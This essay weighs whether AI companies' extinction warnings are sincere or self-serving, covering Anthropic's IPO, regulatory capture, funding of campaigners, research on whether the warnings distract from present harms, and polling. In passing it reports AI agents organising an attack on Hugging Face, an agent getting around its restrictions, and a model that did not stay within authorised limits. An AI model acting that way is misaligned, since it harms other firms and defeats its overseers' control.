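Two months of headlines about extinction evidently didn't ruin Anthropic's share sale. The company sold its shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had planned, and they closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price. But the price doesn't show whether the headlines helped by advertising the company, because investors had other good reasons to buy. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year had grown by 1,300 percent, and Khaleej Times cites an estimate that index funds, which buy a share because it belongs to an index, would take up to 30 percent of those on offer by the end of the year.

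### Rules that shut out rivals

In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. The same month, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

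In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen compared supporters of AI regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers who supported Prohibition. The Baptists thought alcohol was wicked, while the bootleggers stood to make a huge profit selling whisky under a ban. Andreessen wrote that the bootleggers of AI are "CEOs who stand to make more money if regulatory barriers are erected". In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

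Regulation can favor large AI companies over smaller competitors. If a law required every developer to pay for a $5 million audit, a company that spends $1 billion on training a model would add 0.5 percent to its costs, while a start-up that spends $10 million would add 50 percent. Developers of open models can't recall a copy that somebody has downloaded, so a law that made them responsible for whatever other people did with it might persuade them to stop publishing. The accusers had interests of their own, too. Meta gave its models away, Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and Ng runs a fund that builds them.

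If the companies that warn about extinction were aiming for regulatory capture, they should be pressing for strict rules, especially ones that small developers can't escape. The best evidence that they are doing so is from May 2023, when Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, since licensing is a classic way to keep competitors out. However, OpenAI wrote the same month that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high capability threshold without licences or audits.

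The companies' record on actual bills does not fit the charge well. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent EU officials a paper in September 2022 arguing that its general-purpose model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. High-risk systems would have faced much heavier duties under the EU's AI Act. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on large providers, and the draft that the European Parliament approved no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, but took this back within days. The following week he signed the statement on extinction.

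California's SB 1047 was a stronger test, because it addressed catastrophic risk directly. The 2024 bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the models they controlled, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster. Small developers were almost entirely exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Hinton and Bengio supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies, including many whose employers opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered only the largest models and smaller ones might be just as dangerous. People who worry about regulatory capture would expect nearly the opposite, with large companies supporting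 rules that burden their smaller competitors.

Anthropic's position is harder to classify. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that the company publicly opposed SB 1047 and later endorsed "the far weaker SB 53", but Anthropic's opposition was to an early draft of SB 1047. After California's legislators accepted many of the company's amendments, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Those amendments weakened the bill, so this history can support either a cynical or a favorable view of the company. Amodei gives an innocent reason for hesitating in an essay on his website. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic clearly saw that AI might one day threaten humanity, but was much less sure what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and that regulators often lack the information they need.

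Companies and their backers have also spent money on elections. In August 2025 a group called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the first candidate it opposed was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger regulation.

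The main companies have mostly resisted the laws that the warnings inspired. Their resistance is self-interested, but if they were pursuing the kind of regulatory capture Ng described, they would have supported SB 1047. Anthropic comes closest to his description because it campaigns for rules, but the rules it has endorsed apply mainly to companies like itself.

OpenAI's motives for its latest move are unclear. On 9 September 2026, it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said he favoured binding rules that might slow every company down, according to Fortune (2026). Perhaps the attack on Hugging Face had changed minds at OpenAI. But national rules can also replace stricter state laws, and a company under investigation by a US senator has good reasons to look responsible. The details of a law would help to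 distinguish these motives. A company seeking protection from competitors would resist exemptions for small developers, and one seeking to avoid state rules would insist that federal law override them.

Anthropic's support for regulation has also made it enemies in the government that would regulate it. Its prospectus warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company said it might be "disproportionately or selectively targeted". Axios took this phrase to refer to the Trump administration, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026).

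Nolan reports that Trump said in February he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk to national security, and the two sides are still fighting over this in court. The dispute was about how the military may use AI today, so these consequences can't be attributed to Anthropic's warnings about extinction. Still, a company that planned to capture the federal government would probably have handled the dispute differently.

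### Blaming the machine

The charge about blame came first from researchers who study present harms. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru and three colleagues whose paper the pause letter had cited complained that the letter treated AI systems as if they had wills of their own. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, similarly argues about policy that by calling for laws to stop a future superintelligence from controlling society, people avoid discussing how AI companies might control it. He would rather they discussed the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose designers put safety second and which led to important changes in how manufacturers build cars.

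If this view is right, we should expect companies to describe disasters as things that AI does, or that nobody in particular does. Anthropic did this in its prospectus, writing that the risk to humanity arises if AI systems are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". The company didn't specify who would allow this, though for Anthropic's own models it would often be Anthropic. The companies' resistance to SB 1047 also fits this view, since the bill would have let the state hold developers liable for catastrophes.

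But many of the warnings, including Coxon's, directly blame the companies. The charge fits company heads much better than it fits their staff.

The companies have also sometimes paused or delayed their own work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted some outside security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models after another agent got around its restrictions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

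Unlike signing a statement, these pauses cost the companies real money, but they are limited evidence that the companies fear extinction. Every pause followed an incident, and any company whose product had just broken into another firm's computers would want to find out why, if only to avoid lawsuits. A pause based on a forecast alone, before anything had gone wrong, would have been much stronger evidence.

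Anthropic had once promised something close to that in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures hadn't kept up. In February 2026 it dropped the promise, Semafor reported, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is among the strongest evidence for the cynics, because the company gave up a demanding commitment just as it was becoming more likely to matter. Coxon's colleagues gave him a more generous explanation, that if Anthropic stops alone, somebody more careless wins. The two explanations could be told apart only if Anthropic got well ahead of its rivals while its safety measures fell behind, because competition would then no longer justify a refusal to pause.

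In this case the company blames the competition more than the technology. Each company can truthfully say that the others would carry on without it, which leaves nobody responsible for the race. Gebru's complaint would cover this with a small change.

### How people can be sincere and self-interested

Andreessen's comparison is incomplete because the same person can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. In May 2015 Altman e-mailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The e-mail became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not developing AI safely, and set up a competitor. In both cases the founders were afraid before they made their fortunes, and the fear was part of the reason they started the company.

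Self-interest probably distorts some of the company heads' beliefs more than others. The belief that their life's work may kill their children is uncomfortable, and they don't need it to sell software. But the further belief that somebody will build AI anyway, so it had better be them, is very convenient, because it gives them an excuse to ignore the extinction warning. An outsider who suspects them of fooling themselves should therefore be most suspicious of their reasons for continuing.

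Even an entirely self-interested warning could be true. How much it should change a listener's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker was to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose you think there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, and a company head tells you it is. If she would have said so either way, you should stay at 5 percent. If she was three times as likely to warn you when the danger was real, the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14 percent. A strong motive to exaggerate should keep your estimate closer to 5 percent, but it doesn't give you a reason to go below that.

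It is unclear whether AI companies have more to gain from warning about the danger or from denying it. Makers of dangerous products have usually denied the danger, as tobacco companies did, and AI companies also have a motive to do so. Anthropic told investors that a serious accident with anyone's AI could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt its business.

### The campaigners and their funders

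Critics have made a similar charge against the non-profits that spread the warnings. Andreessen wrote that professional AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers". In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

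The funders also have ties to the companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first big investment round, helped found the Future of Life Institute and CSER. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic. Many of these people belong to or sympathise with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time.

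The campaign's demands would be a strange choice for funders trying to enrich themselves. Tallinn signed the 2023 pause letter, and the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, now calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. Either a pause or a prohibition would have made his Anthropic shares worth much less. These donors were also interested in the subject before they made the investments. CSER dates from 2012 and the Future of Life Institute from 2014, while Anthropic was founded in 2021.

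OpenAI suspected that its rival Musk was behind some of its critics. In 2025, during its legal fight with him, it subpoenaed several non-profits, including Encode, which later helped to organise the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that the communications with Musk that OpenAI requested didn't exist.

Attacks of this sort increased after Coxon's resignation. In October 2026 Mowshowitz wrote that opponents had turned to personal attacks on anyone connected with AI safety, mainly effective altruists, in the hope of turning one political side against the whole subject. He is on the side under attack, so he may be too quick to call criticism of funding an attack. Salvaggio, an outsider to the AI safety community, thinks the threats it fears are largely imaginary, but after attending its conferences he reported that the community "is not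 full of cynics and frauds".

Defenders of the donors should accept that relying on so few of them makes the warnings less independent than they may appear. When a dozen organisations with the same funder publish the same warning, a legislator may mistake this for a dozen independent opinions. Staff who came to doubt the danger would have to look for work elsewhere, and the donor would be unlikely to fund a group that set out to prove the risk negligible. The same caution applies to groups that oppose regulation with money from AI investors. One of them, Leading the Future, began with five times as much as Anthropic gave to the side that supports regulation.

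## The charge that the warnings distract from present harms

Even a sincere warning could do harm if it drew attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. According to the distraction hypothesis, attention to extinction risk reduces the attention or resources that go to present harms. Since the spring of 2023, critics have repeated this claim and defenders of the warnings have often denied it, mostly as if the answer were obvious. Researchers have begun to check parts of this causal claim.

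### What the critics wrote

On 31 March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied to the pause letter in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded (DAIR, 2023). They called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They objected that the letter left out three harms already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to make products that enrich a few firms, synthetic media were polluting public information, and power was gathering in very few hands.

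They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the systems' output.

The pause letter said a little more about present harms than the four claimed. It asked whether machines should fill our media with propaganda and called for watermarks on synthetic media, which they say they had proposed themselves. But it didn't mention the workers or the artists. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

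Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, made a fuller case in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. Their examples include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers out of wages. They argue that AI companies use "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. They point to the voluntary commitments that companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless.

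Part of the critics' argument is that language models cannot reason. They compare the models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. That view has been much harder to maintain since OpenAI's agents organised an attack on another company, but the harms the critics list are real whether or not the models can reason.

In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editorial complained that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to build AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) quotes and disputes the passage in which the editorial called such talk "not constructive".

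Others have suggested how the distraction might work. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes a contrast effect, in which privacy violations and misinformation seem trivial compared with human extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same issue. The contrast effect would act on individual readers, whereas finite attention matters more for newspapers and legislatures, which have to choose which issues to take up.

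Critics were still making this charge after the wave of warnings that provoked it had passed. *AI and the falling sky*, a peer-reviewed paper, argues that headlines about existential risk divert attention from sharing AI's benefits and risks fairly. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that AI companies were in effect saying "look over here" so that people would overlook environmental destruction and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

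The hypothesis that extinction warnings distract from present harms combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others. The warnings might draw public concern, press coverage, money and expert time, or policymakers' attention away from those harms. Whether that would be bad is a separate question, since someone who accepts Hinton's 10 percent chance of extinction might welcome a moderate shift of attention.

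### Whether people worry less about present harms

The best evidence on any of the four claims concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom could take part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

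Each participant belonged to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about existential risks, one about immediate harms and one about AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. The researchers realised that this question mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately about its likelihood over the next ten years and its impact if it happened. The third study included all three questions.

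The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. A negative number for immediate harms would support the distraction hypothesis.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
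| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of getting an effect at least this large by luck if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually take a result seriously if P is below 0.05. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, which they had preregistered (published before collecting the data). With that many tests, three or four false alarms would be expected even if no headline had any effect. The adjusted P corrects for the number of tests.

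Reading about extinction made people more worried about extinction and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harms. Both effects in the first study were increases, as were seven of the eight in the second and third studies. In the third study, all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing immediate harms.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study. People who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as the contrast effect predicts. The adjusted P of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual threshold. When the researchers asked again in the third study, with more people, they found a rise of 0.11 points. Based on the P value, the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, so a large distraction is unlikely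 but a small one is still possible. The third study wasn't an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one from each category.

The experiments have other limits. People read five headlines on one occasion, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. Participants could also rate every harm nine out of ten, so the ratings didn't force them to choose between harms. And they answered in 2024, long before Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction on front pages. A poll taken after the resignation, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, still found that more US voters expected widespread job losses than saw a possible threat to human survival. The most important limit is that Hoes and Gilardi studied individuals. A newspaper or a parliament could neglect present harms even if every reader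 and voter cared about them as much as before.

They also found that extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing harm. This fits a different complaint by Gebru and her colleagues, that inflated talk about AI makes people trust chatbots too much, though thinking AI capable of harm isn't the same as trusting it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that fluent text gives a strong impression of a mind behind it, perhaps even to people who know they are talking to a computer. If so, chatbots themselves probably create more misplaced trust than any warning does.

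### Newspaper space

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the simplest version of the complaint about coverage, which is that the more newspaper space goes to human extinction, the less is left for plagiarism and water use. Alexander rejects the theory that AI companies issue the warnings to cause this distraction, but even sincere warnings can crowd out other news.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a recent example in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. The agents' attack on Hugging Face got "a smattering of headlines" when it became public. Coxon's resignation and his prediction of extinction later got orders of magnitude more, by their estimate. They think the media favour existential risk over better-grounded concerns.

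This shows what journalists and readers find exciting, but it is weak evidence that one story displaced the other. The attack became public in July and its details in August, weeks before Coxon's post, so his story can't have taken its place in the news. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say the attack drew little interest because hacks are in the news every day and this one did no known harm to ordinary people. The extinction debate may even have drawn attention to the attack, because Dario Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and many people probably first heard of it that way.

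A proper test of this charge would require counting articles and interpreting the counts carefully. Suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI one year and 10,000 the next, and the number about present harms rises from 300 to 2,000. Coverage of present harms has grown almost sevenfold, but its share of AI coverage has fallen from 30 to 20 percent. Critics could cite the smaller share, and defenders could cite the larger total. Neither figure would show how many articles about present harms newspapers would have published without the warnings.

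*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites Google search data from 2023 in which interest in AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady while talk of extinction spread. Copyright may be an exception, since searches about it tended to be somewhat lower when searches about existential risk were higher, after allowing for general interest in AI. But a release such as GPT-4 could affect all of these searches at once, so the pattern doesn't establish that interest in either topic affected interest in the other. Searches are also a rough substitute for counts of articles.

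### Money and researchers' time

The groups that study present harms did not lose their main funders after the warnings of spring 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The foundation's grants to DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two years. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on rights, workers and democracy.

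These grants make an immediate collapse in funding very unlikely, but they can't rule out a slower decline. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of these before the warnings. Showing a lasting trend would require several more years of figures, covering governments and universities as well as foundations.

Work on extinction risk takes money from work on AI's present harms only if its donors would otherwise have been likely to fund the latter. Two of those donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, might not fund research on biased hiring software if they lost interest in extinction. Effective altruists also support work on malaria and animal welfare, so the money could easily go there instead.

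Researchers' time is harder to replace, because a computer scientist who spends a year on deceptive AI agents can't spend the same year on face recognition. Some students have surely chosen one career over the other after hearing Hinton or Bengio. But the profession as a whole doesn't seem preoccupied with extinction, since very few researchers in the study that Portfolio cited named existential risk as their main concern.

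### The attention of policymakers

Bender and Hanna's complaint about regulators is perhaps the most serious part of the charge, because the remedies they want require laws. If warnings about extinction had pushed present harms off the agenda, one would expect the rules written just after the warnings to neglect those harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference.

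California is a better example, because it had to decide on both kinds of rule in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk. International meetings may be different. The British government's AI summit in November 2023 put much more emphasis on extreme risks, although *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* compares this to climate summits that discuss global warming and leave air pollution to others.

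These examples don't show what governments would have done without the warnings. Biden's order, for instance, might have been stricter about bias. Introducing a bill is also easy, and most bills never become law. The evidence supports only the conclusion that present harms stayed on the agenda.

The warnings of autumn 2026 competed more intensely for attention. Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky's co-author, had arranged to meet one member of Congress in Washington. According to an Intelligencer report that Mowshowitz quotes, about six members came through the room, asking questions such as "How much time do we have?" They couldn't spend that hour on present harms such as deepfakes, but they may well have otherwise spent it on something unrelated to AI, in which case the meeting took no attention from those harms.

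### The argument step by step

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* turns the critics' scattered remarks into an argument with two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
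- Politicians aim their laws at future developments.

The other premise is that if the warnings have these effects, they distract from the harms AI causes today. The paper concludes that the argument is largely unsupported. One of its seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so readers have some cause to check the paper's reasoning carefully.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the paper finds no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. Its explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and made people worry. That explains the 2023 boom well but overlooks an earlier effect. Fear of dangerous AI in the wrong hands helped persuade the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic to start their companies, which have since attracted enormous investment. The critics are right to that extent, though more money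 for AI doesn't by itself mean less attention to the people it harms.

The paper points out that professors, politicians and philanthropists also signed the statement of May 2023, and that executives dominate debates in many industries because they are rich and powerful. The point about executives is convincing, but the range of signatories doesn't answer Gebru and her colleagues, who had written that these decisions shouldn't be up to academics either. Even if all the signatories were independent of the industry, the list could still leave out the gig workers.

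The paper replies that companies do respond to present harms. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called historically inaccurate and biased pictures from its Gemini system "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. But those pictures embarrassed Google in front of its customers, and companies have less reason to discuss harms their customers never see, such as the working conditions of people who label training data. The paper's stronger reply is that a company would probably attract more regulation if it frightened the public about future AI as a diversion.

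Newsom's decisions and Biden's order are evidence against the fourth effect. The philosopher David Thorstad has accused political leaders of using existential risk to hide their failures on present problems, but Newsom did the opposite.

The second premise assumes that attention to one risk reduces attention to another. The paper argues that concern about AI can spread from one risk to others, and the small increases that Hoes and Gilardi found fit this better than a strict trade-off. But the paper's argument requires all four effects together, so it is easier to refute than the original charge, since a critic needs to show only one way the warnings leave people worse protected. For example, the critics might be right about politicians even if they were wrong about investment.

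### Attempts to join the two concerns

When the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023, its director, Dan Hendrycks, replied to this criticism that societies can manage several risks at once, calling it a matter of "yes/and", not "either/or". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the next day, disputed the choice of priority, arguing that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, like a pandemic or a war already under way. It added that if the signers thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centres.

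People can worry about present harms and extinction at the same time, but it is harder to fund work on both, so it helps if the same work addresses both. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in TIME that August that fixing AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction (Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*). If a law made companies report whenever an AI system deceived its users, the reports would help people whom a chatbot had cheated out of money, and would also warn researchers if more capable systems began to deceive their developers.

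The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further and questions the division itself. She distinguishes decisive risks, which involve a sudden catastrophe such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms gradually wear down a society's resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of chatbots that answer questions without sending readers to news sites, which speeds up the decline of journalism. A country without reliable news may cope badly with a pandemic or cyberattack.

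On this account, someone who works on misinformation may already be reducing existential risk, which partly answers the charge of distraction. That doesn't mean every present harm leads towards catastrophe. A wrongful arrest is a terrible injustice even if it doesn't affect civilisation's survival, and people who care about it shouldn't have to prove that it does. Accumulating harms could also more plausibly lead to collapse than to human extinction, which would need some further cause.

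In autumn 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor called for a "big tent" safety movement. They wrote in AI as Normal Technology that the present movement's focus on superintelligence and extinction is "actively counterproductive" to a broader idea of safety. They think the people who warn of extinction are sincere but wrong. They do agree with these people that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, and they think Amodei's fear of agents taking over the internet deserves study.

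The critics' evidence on pandemics gives some reason to doubt their charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms. A 2019 report from a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. Governments did too little before COVID-19 and have funded only a fraction of what is needed since. They neglected this sober, well-grounded warning even though it wasn't competing with talk of superintelligence, so present harms might not get much more attention if people stopped talking about extinction.

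Narayanan and Kapoor also write that Coxon's resignation made AI safety "finally break through" to the public. The movement might lose that audience if it dropped extinction from its message. But if it keeps warning of extinction and the predicted dates pass without a disaster, the public might stop believing any of its warnings, including those about cyberattacks. Which loss would be greater depends largely on whether the extinction warnings are correct, and the two sides disagree about that.

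People who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harms have practical reasons to work together. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may never get what it wants without a broader base among ordinary people, many of whom care more about their jobs. The two sides also share opponents. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes a "tech right" that wants AI development free of regulation, and notes that Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay dismissed fears of both mass unemployment and extinction. People who want to protect workers and people who want to prevent an AI takeover can both expect opposition from his political group at the next election.

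### Where a choice remains

An alliance wouldn't remove every conflict, because a law has to say what it covers. SB 1047 covered only the models that cost the most to train, which makes sense if the danger comes from the most capable systems. Police software that identifies the wrong man can cost far less to train, so the bill wouldn't have helped him. A law about how employers, landlords and police use AI would help people like him, but it wouldn't cover an experiment inside a company's laboratory, where the attack on Hugging Face began. A legislature can pass both laws, but if it has time or votes for only one this year, the people the other would protect have to wait.

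Regulators face the same problem with staff, since an inspector who can tell whether a mortgage lender's software discriminates against black applicants may not know how to test an AI agent for deception. Some tasks within a company also address one kind of harm more than the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which could reduce present harms but might do little against a system that seeks power.

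Sometimes the two aims conflict directly. Gebru and her colleagues want companies to document and disclose how they build their models, so that outsiders can hold them to account. Paul Christiano fears that somebody could steal the techniques behind a very powerful system, and publishing the design would make those techniques available to anyone. Similarly, restricting open models might keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists, but it would leave more power with a few large companies, which is one of the three harms on DAIR's list. Companies could show their designs to a regulator in confidence, which would address much of Christiano's worry, but the artists and gig workers would then have to trust the regulator to look after their interests.

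## What the public made of the warnings

The share of Americans who tell pollsters that AI might wipe out humanity has ranged from 27 to 76 percent, mostly because the questions were worded differently. News reports of the results also tend to mix up whether people have heard of the risk, think it is real, care about it more than other problems, and support a policy because of it. Someone can hear of the risk and believe in it without ranking it highly or wanting a new law.

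### How many people the September warnings reached

Jacob Coxon's resignation post had the largest known audience of any extinction warning, with 150 million views according to Bloomberg. Constantin also cites a WIRED report that his posts reached more than 100 million people within days.

A post can have more views than readers, however, because X can count the same person more than once. If the average reader came across the post three times, 150 million views would mean 50 million readers. WIRED's number may also be based on views, since that is the figure X displays publicly.

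View counts also don't measure what viewers thought. They include people who read the whole thread and lost sleep over it, scrolled past it, opened it to make fun of it, or had already been worried about AI for years. Finding out whether people believe the warnings requires asking them.

### Whether people think it could happen

In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter and before the one-sentence statement on extinction, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

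In September 2026, after Coxon's post, Quinnipiac University asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned.

It is tempting to conclude that concern rose from 46 to 73 percent in three and a half years. But something that could potentially threaten survival is much less specific than something that will end the human race. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, used similarly loose wording in 2023, and 76 percent of US voters agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. With that poll as the baseline, concern hasn't risen at all. (Neither comparison is sound, because the pollsters also used different samples.)

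In the most widely reported poll of September 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, the week after Coxon's post. Seventeen percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that another 15 percent saw a very small risk and 7 percent none.

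The 63 percent in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) is the total of the first three groups. But a person who puts the chance at 2 percent could reasonably call it either moderate or very small, and people can call a risk moderate without fearing it.

The lowest figure comes from a question about what people expect. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27 percent of registered voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

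| Date | Pollster and sample | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov, 20,810 US adults | How concerned they were that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| 2023 | AI Policy Institute, US voters | Whether AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | 76% agreed |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument, 3,008 US registered voters | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% said likely |
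| September 2026 | Public First for Politico, 2,064 US adults | How large the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 63% said moderate or higher |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University, US adults | How concerned they were that AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

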